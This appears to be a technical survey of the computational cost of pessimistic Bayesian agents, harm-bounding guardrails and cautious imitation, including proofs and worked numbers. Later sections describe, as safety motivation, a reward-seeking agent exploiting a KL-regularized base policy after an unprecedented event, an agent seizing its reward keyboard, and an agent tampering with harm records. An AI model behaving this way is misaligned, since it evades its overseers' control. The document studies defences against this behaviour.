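# Tractable algorithms for robust and conservative Bayesian decisions under model uncertainty

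## Decisions when the model may be wrong, and why they are costly to compute

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world, updates them as data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In robust decision theory, the agent allows that an unlikely hypothesis may be true and ruinous, so it compares actions by how badly they could turn out across a set of hypotheses. Conservative Bayesian methods combine the two by having the agent use its probabilities to pick the set, then choose an action based on the worst case within it. The theory of these methods is fairly well developed, but exact calculation is infeasible for all but small problems.

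### Hypotheses, weights and policies

A hypothesis (sometimes called a "world model" or "theory") is a complete probabilistic account of what the agent will observe after each action. To be complete, a hypothesis about a warehouse robot must give a probability to every sensor reading that could follow every sequence of movements.

Each hypothesis h starts with a prior weight w(h), and the weights sum to one. Once the agent has data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight:

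w(h | D) = w(h) · P_h(D) / Σ_g w(g) · P_g(D)

Here P_h(D) is the probability of the data under h. A hypothesis gains weight when it made the observed data more probable than its rivals did. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis g the agent considers.

A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything the agent has observed so far, and the return is the total reward that follows, usually with later rewards counting for less. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define the value of a policy π under a hypothesis ν, from time t on, as

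V = (1 − γ) · E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ]

where E is the expectation when π picks the actions and ν generates the observations and rewards. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie there.

Much of the algorithmic work assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the world is always in one of a set of states, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Backgammon is close to an MDP because what can happen next depends on the current position, however the players reached it. Cohen and Hutter drop this assumption and let a hypothesis depend on the whole history, arguing that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever encounters exactly the same state twice.

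A decision-maker can be uncertain about what will happen under a given model, and also about which model is true. Someone who is sure that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw, however many throws they have seen. Someone who suspects that the die is loaded is unsure which model is true, and observing throws reduces that doubt. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate this second kind of uncertainty with a committee of wise humans whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody can tell which. Averaging their forecasts of harm amounts to a vote, which fails when the right member is in an alarmed minority. Relying on the highest forecast is safe, because the right member's forecast cannot be higher. But it also lets one alarmist block everything, so it matters how plausible a theory must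 be before its holder joins the committee.

The argument works only if the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight. This assumption is called realizability, and its failure is called misspecification. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class large enough to make the assumption harmless, consisting of all semicomputable world-models, roughly every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. No computer can work through that class. More generally, the more hypotheses an agent considers to be sure of including the true one, the more it has to compute.

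### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose an agent can act or wait, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Acting pays | Waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.09 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 0.01 | −300 | 5 |

Equal prior weights would produce these weights if the data were ten times as probable under A as under B, and ninety times as probable under A as under C. Rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 would not change any of the choices below.

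An agent that averages computes 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × (−300) = 6.9 for acting. This is more than the 5 for waiting, so it acts. It would switch to waiting if the weight of C rose above about 0.016.

In Cohen and Hutter's cautious rule, the pessimism level β determines which hypotheses the agent considers. The agent adds hypotheses to a set in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, where a policy's worst-case value is its value under the hypothesis in the set least favorable to it. At β = 0.95, A alone does not have enough weight, but A and B together have 0.99, so the set is A and B. The worst-case value of acting is then 10, and the agent acts. At β = 0.995, the set must also include C, which lowers the worst-case value of acting to −300, so the agent waits. Cohen and Hutter prove that,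 given realizability, a sufficiently high β makes certain unprecedented events improbable.

The two rules respond differently to changes in the table. If the loss under C is a million instead of 300, the agent at β = 0.95 still acts, because C is outside its set and the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. The averaging agent stops acting once the loss passes 490. If acting under C instead yields 4, slightly less than waiting, the agent at β = 0.995 still waits, giving up 5 units that it is 99% sure of gaining. A worst-case rule can therefore be more or less careful than averaging, depending on β and the stakes.

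The rule protects against uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, but not against chance outcomes under a given hypothesis. If the three hypotheses are replaced with a single one under which acting yields 10 with probability 0.99 and −300 with probability 0.01, the expected payoff is still 6.9. But the set now contains only this hypothesis at every β, so acting is valued at 6.9 and the agent acts however pessimistic it is. In the original example, if the designers had not thought of C and had listed only A and B, no setting of β would make the agent wait.

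### Finding the posterior, the worst hypothesis and the plan

A decision problem with three hypotheses and two actions can be solved by hand. In a problem of realistic size, the agent faces three separate computations, and an easy one does not make the others easy.

A Bayesian decision requires the posterior. Computing it with Bayes' rule involves a sum over all hypotheses, and their number tends to grow very quickly with the size of the problem. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. Each possible string is a hypothesis, so there are 1,024, few enough for a computer to list. A string of a hundred digits would give about 10³⁰, which is too many to list. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that extracting enough information from a single hard-to-interpret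 signal can also make the Bayes-optimal choice intractable.

A cautious agent needs to find the worst plausible hypothesis for the action it is considering. A good approximation of the posterior is not enough, because a hypothesis's posterior weight does not indicate whether it predicts disaster for that action. The agent has to search for the hypothesis, and the result depends on the action. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list posterior estimation and the search for a cautious theory as separate open problems.

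It also needs a plan that does well against that hypothesis. When later actions can depend on what the agent observes, the number of possible policies is enormous. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a 308-digit number. For a known MDP, dynamic programming avoids searching through them all. The planner starts at the last step and works backward, computing the best value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. For 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, this takes about five million multiplications.

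Efficient planning depends on treating each state separately. A worst case over whole hypotheses prevents this, because a single hypothesis must hold for the entire future. If hypothesis A is the worst for a policy in the first room and hypothesis B is the worst in the second, the planner cannot assume A in one room and B in the other. Changing the policy can also change which hypothesis is worst, so the planner cannot separate the search for the worst hypothesis from the choice of policy.

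Averaging over a prior allows more computational shortcuts than guarding against a worst case. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on robust Bayesian analysis, restates the classical result that a decision rule minimizes expected loss under a prior exactly when, for almost every possible observation, it picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. An agent can therefore wait for the observation and optimize then. With twenty possible observations and two actions, it makes one comparison instead of choosing among 2²⁰ (about a million) complete rules. This shortcut does not generally work for a worst case fixed in advance. In the statistician Abraham Wald's framework, an imagined opponent picks the probability distribution before the data arrive, and the worst-case risk is an average over all the data that might have come. *Uncertainty Quantification of the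 4th kind* (2021) points out that, as a result, a discrete approximation of the worst-case distribution may put too little weight near the actual observation.

### What "tractable" and "NP-hard" mean

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. From here on, a problem is called tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is faster than any fixed power of n. For n = 100, a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes n² steps in a hundredth of a millisecond but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

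For many problems, nobody knows a polynomial algorithm, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all groups. The class NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers have a quickly checkable proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are themselves NP-hard, so either all of them have polynomial algorithms or none do. Which of these is true is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026.

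Planning against a worst case can be computationally hard. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proves that finding a policy that guarantees a given return is NP-hard in MDPs where the uncertainty is coupled across states by a limit on how many states may depart from their expected behavior. This holds even if the unknown quantities at each state can vary only along a line segment.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem (one that is both in NP and NP-hard), needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm runs in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to a polynomial factor, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm brings nothing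 new for the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of places. NP-hardness proofs remain valid, but arguments that rely on the hypothesis to show that a problem must take exponential time do not, though their conclusions may still be true.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and particular instances are often easier to solve. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, code-breaking aside, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP. That helps an agent that wants a good answer, but guaranteeing that an answer is the best can take much more computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers needed until May 2004, and about 85 years of processor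 time, to prove that no shorter trip existed. The same difference arises when an agent searches for the worst plausible hypothesis. Finding one hypothesis under which acting is harmful is enough to justify waiting, but to certify that acting is safe, the agent must prove that the plausible set contains no such hypothesis.

### Data, training time and decision time

A method that needs little computation per observation may still need many observations, and a faster computer does little to reduce that number. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the logarithm of the ratio between the true hypothesis's weight and a rival's grows on average by a fixed amount per observation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Suppose hypothesis A is true and gives a coin probability 0.5 of heads, while hypothesis C gives it 0.6. It then takes roughly 113 tosses to cut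 the weight of C relative to A by a factor of ten, though the arithmetic per toss is negligible. If A and C disagree only about what happens after the agent acts, an agent that keeps waiting can collect data forever without changing the ratio of their weights.

Designers may accept weeks of computation before deployment because it happens only once, but computation at each decision recurs, often under a deadline. A guardrail, a run-time check that rejects an action whose estimated probability of harm is too high, must meet that deadline. In the experiment with ten actions, an episode lasts at most 25 steps, so checking every action at every step takes up to 250 checks, each with its own search for a cautious hypothesis. Even a polynomial-time algorithm may be too slow for this. An algorithm that needs n²⁰ steps is tractable by definition, but at n = 100 it needs 10⁴⁰ steps, which is far too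 many to run.

### Five responses

*Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th kind* compares the pure worst case, Bayesian inference and Wald's decision theory on accuracy, robustness and the amount of computation required, and finds that each falls short on at least one of these. Work on conservative decisions has since gone in five directions.

One approach keeps the worst case over the posterior but approximates it, for instance by amortized inference, which means training a network once so that it later answers posterior queries quickly. Another replaces the posterior's set of plausible hypotheses with an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions chosen so that the worst case is easy to find and backward planning works again. A third uses a set of priors instead of a single one. *Quasi-Bayesian Strategies for Efficient Plan Generation* (2013) describes a planning problem in which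 this reduced computation rather than adding to it, because an agent whose preferences leave several actions admissible may take any of them and stop computing. In other designs, the agent hands some decisions to a mentor (a trusted person or policy) or adjusts its caution to the losses it observes. The last approach averages over the hypotheses, which removes the search for the worst one but still requires computing the posterior and the plan.

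## Worst case over the most probable hypotheses

Designers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so Cohen and Hutter looked for an agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it. Their agent plans for the worst case among the hypotheses it still considers probable. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and their co-authors have since extended the idea to imitation and to run-time checks on proposed actions. Their theorems assume little about the environment beyond realizability, but they acknowledge that the agents in these theorems can be run only with very simple classes of hypotheses.

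### The β-pessimistic agent

The β-pessimistic agent applies the cautious rule from the earlier example anew at each time step. Write M_β for the set of hypotheses that the rule selects at pessimism level β. The agent then follows the policy

π_β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π under hypothesis ν from the current history onward. Cohen and Hutter adapted this from an optimistic agent by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, which assumes the best case so that it will explore. Assuming the worst case has the opposite effect and discourages the agent from trying anything new.

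On its own, such an agent may wait forever and never learn what reward acting would have brought, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose an action on its behalf. Because the agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, it keeps a separate posterior over the mentor's possible policies and updates it whenever the mentor acts.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. It then computes X, the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world, and Y, the highest worst-case value the agent can secure by itself. It defers if X exceeds Y plus a random positive number Z, drawn, for example, uniformly between 0 and 2. In that case, if X = 0.7 and Y = 0.5, the agent defers with probability 0.1, the chance that Z is below 0.2. The agent also defers whenever Y = 0, which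 happens when every policy available to it has a worst-case value of zero. The safety proof depends on this rule. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that the rule applies only finitely often.

They prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, then with probability 1 the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

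The proof uses the fact that, as data accumulate, each hypothesis either loses its weight or comes to predict the same future observations as the true one. The hypotheses in M_β therefore end up correctly predicting the consequences of the actions the agent actually takes. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent would keep deferring with a probability that does not shrink to zero, and would keep seeing where the mentor's actions lead. The hypotheses in M_β would then come to predict those consequences correctly too. The worst-case value of the mentor's policy would approach its true value, and an agent that maximizes worst-case value would choose something at least as good, which contradicts the supposition. Once the mentor's policy is no longer better than the agent's, X rarely exceeds Y + Z, and the agent gradually stops deferring.

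The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it averages 0.75. At every β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For richer environments, they argue only informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on any regularity in its observations that it is 99% sure is real, and that people seem to miss such regularities very often.

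These performance results do not include a convergence rate. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for agents in environments this general. They note that total regret cannot be bounded in such environments, because they may contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety result concerns an event E, which can be any yes-or-no property of the history so far together with the next action, such as "this action cuts the power to the hospital". Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

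1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either E never happens, or the mentor chooses the action that first brings it about. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. Nobody has to write E down or even be able to recognize it.

The proof uses a hypothesis μ_E that agrees with the true environment μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The hypothesis class must contain μ_E, so Cohen and Hutter include every environment that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits. A program for μ_E runs the program for μ and also checks at each step whether E has occurred, so it stays within the limits if the check takes little enough time and memory. The constant c_E is the ratio of the prior weights, w(μ_E) / w(μ).

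As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at c_E:

w(μ_E | h) = c_E · w(μ | h)

where h is the history. However much uneventful experience the agent gathers, none of it counts against the copy.

Suppose next that β is greater than 1 − w(μ_E | h). Then M_β must contain μ_E, because the other hypotheses have a total weight of only 1 − w(μ_E | h). Under μ_E, a policy whose next action causes E earns nothing from then on, so its worst-case value is zero. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it, and E does not happen. If none does, then Y = 0 and the agent defers to the mentor.

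It remains to show that the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β forever. Since that weight is c_E times the weight of the truth, the question is how far the weight of the truth can fall. Misleading data can lower it. But when μ generates the data, the inverse weight 1/w(μ | h) is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. After a further observation x, Bayes' rule gives

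1/w(μ | h, x) = P(x) / (P_μ(x) · w(μ | h))

where P(x) is the posterior predictive, the probability of x averaged over all hypotheses by posterior weight. To find the expected value, multiply by P_μ(x) and sum over x. The factor P_μ(x) cancels, the probabilities P(x) sum to one, and 1/w(μ | h) is left.

A coin toss illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the true hypothesis gives heads probability 0.5, its only rival gives 0.8, and the two have equal prior weights. The inverse of the true hypothesis's weight starts at 2, then rises to 2.6 after heads or falls to 1.4 after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average after one toss is still 2.

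By Doob's inequality, a non-negative martingale has probability at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues, who use the same argument, compare the inverse weight to a share price. If the price had a probability above 1/c of rising c-fold, an investor could make money on average by buying at the start and selling only after such a rise, but nobody can expect to profit from holding a martingale. The weight of the truth therefore has probability at most 1/c of ever falling to w(μ)/c. Setting c = c_E · w(μ) / (1 − β) completes the proof. Except with probability (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)), the weight of the truth stays above (1 − β)/c_E, so the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β.

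A single β covers many events at once. The guarantee fails for E only if the weight of the truth falls below a level that depends on c_E, and this level is lower for events with larger constants. The same bound therefore holds jointly for all events whose constant is at least c_E, so there is no need to add their failure probabilities.

One consequence is that if E is "an action the mentor would never take", and checking this takes little enough computation, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero as β approaches 1. Another is that, with the same high probability, the agent has no incentive to cause an unprecedented event as a means to reward, because every plan that does so has a worst-case value of zero from that point on.

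Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning, informally, to an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard. The data fit both the hypothesis that the reward is whatever someone types there and the hypothesis that it is the operators' satisfaction. An agent that averages over them could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is correct. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses would value the takeover at no more than its reward under the satisfaction hypothesis, which is presumably low. They add that nobody should rely on this argument until it is made rigorous.

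### How close to 1 must β be?

To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the theorem requires 1 − β to be at most δ · c_E · w(μ). Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001, c_E is 0.01, and designers tolerate a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷, so β must be at least 0.9999999. At β = 0.99999 the guaranteed probability of success is zero, and at β = 0.95 the formula gives −4,999. An agent at β = 0.95 may still be safe in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

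Designers can improve one of the two constants by having the mentor take the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. Cohen and Hutter expect this posterior to give the true hypothesis much more weight. If the weight rises to 0.5, β = 0.99995 is enough. The other constant does not improve this way, because μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens.

The value of c_E depends on how much less probable the prior makes the altered copy than the original. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program, c_E = 0.01 means the check for E adds fewer than seven bits. If the check adds 100 bits, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰, and with the other numbers as before, 1 − β must be roughly 10⁻³⁵.

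This weakens the informal argument for good performance, which assumes an agent that is 99% pessimistic. At β = 0.9999999, the agent can rely only on regularities that are almost certain, and the formal results guarantee only mentor-level performance. M_β can also become very large. If a million hypotheses share the posterior weight equally, it contains all of them at this β.

### Bounding the probability of harm

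Bengio and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to a guardrail. A separate system proposes an action, each hypothesis gives a probability that the action leads to harm, and the guardrail bases its decision on a cautious estimate of that probability. Their theorems specify how plausible a theory must be for its forecast to count, a question the committee example left open.

Take the three hypotheses from before, with the same posterior weights, and let each forecast harm from some action as follows.

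| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm | Weight ÷ total weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.091 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.010 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.012.

For observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues define the cautious hypothesis as the one with the largest product of weight and harm, here C. Their Proposition 3.3 states that, after some number N of observations, the cautious hypothesis always predicts at least as much harm as the true one. With independent data the true hypothesis eventually has the largest weight, and from then on the proof takes one line. If t is the true hypothesis and c the cautious one, then

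w(t) · harm(c) ≥ w(c) · harm(c) ≥ w(t) · harm(t)

and dividing by w(t) gives harm(c) ≥ harm(t). The first inequality holds because t has the largest weight, and the second because c has the largest product.

The proposition doesn't give a value for N, and before N the estimate can be too low. If A predicted harm with probability 0.1, its product would be 0.09 and the guardrail would use 0.1 as its estimate, even if C were true and the real probability were 0.9. An agent's observations also aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier.

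For data of any kind, Bengio and colleagues use the martingale again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ · w(t), where w(t) is its prior weight. This implies Proposition 4.3, the weaker of their two general bounds. With the same probability, at all times and for all actions, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior weight and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ · w(t). The bound holds because the maximum includes the true hypothesis, whose product is at least δ · w(t) times the true probability of harm.

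Dividing by δw(t) can make the bound too large to be useful. Suppose only A, B and C remain from a thousand hypotheses that started with equal weights, so that w(t) is 0.001. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.009 / 0.00005 = 180, which is useless as a limit on a probability. If there had been only three hypotheses from the start, the bound would be 0.54.

Proposition 4.5 avoids the division by restricting the set of hypotheses. The set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). With hypotheses ranked by posterior weight, it contains each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The last column of the table uses this rule. If α is less than δ · w(t), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest forecast from any hypothesis in the set.

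The condition on α ensures that the set keeps the true hypothesis. Except with probability δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ · w(t), so it stays above α. Any hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set, because the running total in the definition is never more than 1. With a larger α, the true hypothesis could drop out of the set while its weight was still above δ · w(t), and the proof would not cover that case.

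Bengio and colleagues show that the limit on how far the true hypothesis's posterior probability can fall is essentially the best possible. In their example, the true hypothesis gives the first observation probability δ, its only rival gives it probability 1, and the two agree about everything afterward. That observation occurs with probability δ. When it does, if the true hypothesis has a small prior, its posterior falls to about δ times that prior and stays there.

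With three equally weighted hypotheses and δ = 0.05, as in the table, α must be below 0.0167. At α = 0.015 the set contains A and B, and the bound on harm is 0.02. If the three are what remain of a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, α must be below 0.00005. The set then includes C, and the bound is 0.9. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so designers have to guess its prior weight, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on how to do so.

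The set also helps when an agent might tamper with the process that records harm in the data. Suppose one hypothesis tracks the harm that occurs and another tracks the harm that the process records. While the process works, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. For a small enough α, the set very probably contains both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. As with μ and μ_E, data gathered before the event cannot remove the hypothesis that predicts harm from it.

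### How many hypotheses the set can contain

The set defined by α is always finite, even if the class is not, and its definition limits its size. Let S be the total weight of the hypotheses collected so far and v the weight of the next one. That hypothesis qualifies if v ≥ α(S + v), which rearranges to S + v ≥ S/(1 − α). Each new member therefore multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). Starting from the weight w₁ of the top hypothesis, N members have a total weight of at least w₁ / (1 − α)^(N−1). This cannot exceed 1, so

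N ≤ 1 + ln(1/w₁) / (−ln(1 − α))

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001, δ is 0.05, and the top hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.1, then α must be just under 0.00005. The limit is then 1 + 2.303/0.00005, or about 46,000 hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues use a simpler limit in their proofs. The last of N members has the lowest weight, so it has at most 1/N of the members' total weight. It must also have at least α of that total, so N is at most 1/α, which is 20,000 here. The true maximum is not far below that, since a top hypothesis with weight 0.1 and 18,000 others with weight 0.00005 each would all qualify.

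A computer can check forecasts of harm from 20,000 hypotheses if each forecast is quick to compute. But it must first find the 20,000 most probable hypotheses in a class that may be extremely large or infinite. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

### Imitating a mentor with a finite bound on queries

Cohen and colleagues first used the set for an agent that has no reward to maximize and only imitates a demonstrator, who serves as the mentor. Each hypothesis is a possible policy of the demonstrator. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it. If the policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if one policy in the set goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3,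 and the only other policy goes left with 0.4 and right with 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with 0.3, and asks with 0.3.

Writing θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, w for the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| for the number of actions, they prove

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The right side is finite even though the sum runs over an infinite lifetime, whereas the results for the β-pessimistic agent hold only in the limit. The cube appears because the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks, which adds a factor of θ_t to a bound on the squared disagreement between plausible policies. The bound still permits infinitely many queries, as long as they become less frequent. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would query the demonstrator about 2,000 times in the first million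 steps.

With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays in the set forever. While it does, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. Counting the actions it gets by asking, it takes each action with at most 1 + θ_t times the demonstrator's probability. Cohen and colleagues derive from this that events the demonstrator makes extremely unlikely stay unlikely under the imitator, provided that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who is acting. Unlike earlier theorems on imitation, this result doesn't require the environment to reset. However, the bound on a bad event's probability under the imitator shrinks slowly, only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator.

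With ten actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00005, the query bound is about 2 × 10¹⁸. Cohen and colleagues call its cubic dependence on α unfortunate. Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as the fourth power of 1/w, and they do not know whether a better rate is possible.

In their toy simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorem's bound. It had about half a million candidate policies for recommending restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, it asked an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The bound for this case is around 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the candidates had equal prior weights. The example was easy to compute because the posterior split into twelve independent parts with three possible values each.

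The same method supports the strongest argument against averaging. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model for good results and penalize its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base policy that predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose the base policy is a Bayesian average over a class of hypotheses about those people. For every hypothesis, the class also contains a copy that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Past data cannot count against the copies, so the average gives them some weight. If their total weight is 2⁻²⁰, a reward-seeking agent can wait for E and then behave exactly as the copies predict, while incurring at most 20 bits of divergence over its lifetime.

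More training data barely helps, because it only makes the simplest unprecedented event slightly more complicated. These are the same kind of altered copies as in the precedent theorem, but here they have the opposite effect. An averaging imitator gives them some probability, which the agent can exploit. A pessimistic imitator takes the minimum over plausible policies, so a single policy that rules an action out is enough to make it ask for help. The paper reports an experiment in which an agent, trained by reinforcement learning with the language model Mixtral as its base policy, exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. The results were bad but not catastrophic. The paper could not test the pessimistic imitator, which is intractable and has no suitable approximation yet.

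### The authors on intractability

Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to prove their theorem, because they make too few assumptions to ensure a tractable posterior. They consider their agent tractable only when the class of hypotheses is very simple. They hope that approximations will preserve the results in practice, perhaps even in theory, and that any progress on heuristics for Bayesian reasoning will also benefit pessimistic agents.

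An appendix to their paper does contain an algorithm that aims to choose actions within ε of the best. It first has to find M_β, even though the total weight of an infinite class is an infinite sum. It examines hypotheses in descending order of prior weight and multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The product can't exceed the prior weight, so eventually the unexamined hypotheses have too little prior weight to change which hypotheses belong in the set, and the search stops.

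The planning step takes time that grows exponentially with how many steps the algorithm looks ahead. The algorithm looks ahead until discounting makes later rewards worth less than ε, and it lists every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to that horizon. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible combinations, so there are 8⁴⁴ sequences, or about 5 × 10³⁹.

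The algorithm also departs from the definition of π_β by picking the worst hypothesis anew at each step instead of using one for the whole future. Suppose one hypothesis gives a reward of 0 now and 1 at the next step, and another gives 1 now and 0 at the next step. Without discounting, each gives 1 in total, so the worst-case value is 1, but the stepwise calculation gives 0. The argument for the precedent theorem still holds, because a plan that triggers E has a value of zero either way. The proofs of mentor-level performance are for the original definition, and an agent that undervalues its own plans may defer to the mentor more often.

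In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Michael Cohen (2023) writes that both the pessimistic agent and the imitator need more efficient algorithms for quantifying uncertainty. He developed one for Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method for learning an unknown function from examples. With n data points, the standard calculation takes time proportional to n³, while his takes time proportional to n log n. For a million points, that means about 20 million operations instead of about 10¹⁸, up to constant factors. His algorithm speeds up the calculation of the posterior for Gaussian processes, but finding the worst hypothesis and planning still require other algorithms.

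Bengio and colleagues see amortized inference as a plausible way for the guardrail to estimate the posterior and find a cautious hypothesis at run time. They add that a complete hypothesis will usually be too large to handle, so the bounds may have to work with partial explanations. Bengio's blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that the approach is still attractive because estimates of the posterior can converge to the exact one as computing power grows, without unlimited data. Safety would then improve with more computation, whereas in most accounts of catastrophic risk it gets worse as systems become more powerful.

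In more recent work from this group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) study a guardrail that tests the harm predicted by a trained approximation of the Bayesian posterior. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. They measure danger by the exact posterior, whereas Proposition 4.5 bounds harm under the true hypothesis. The guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

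## Approximating the posterior and searching it for the worst plausible hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines hypotheses one at a time, which is feasible only for very simple classes. To apply the same worst-case rule to larger classes, researchers have turned to random sampling and to neural networks that learn to approximate the posterior. Both can work well for estimating averages over the posterior, because missing an improbable hypothesis usually changes an average little. Finding the worst plausible hypothesis is much harder, and most algorithms that run today replace the search with a measure of the agent's uncertainty that is easier to compute.

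### Hardness results

A Bayesian network describes many uncertain quantities with a graph. An arrow from "rain" to "wet road" means that the probability of a wet road depends on whether it rained. Inference means computing the probability of one quantity given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. A network can represent a logical formula with a fair coin for each variable and a final node that is true when the coins satisfy the formula. The final node has a probability above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so computing that probability solves 3-SAT. Inference is much easier in some networks, as *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out.

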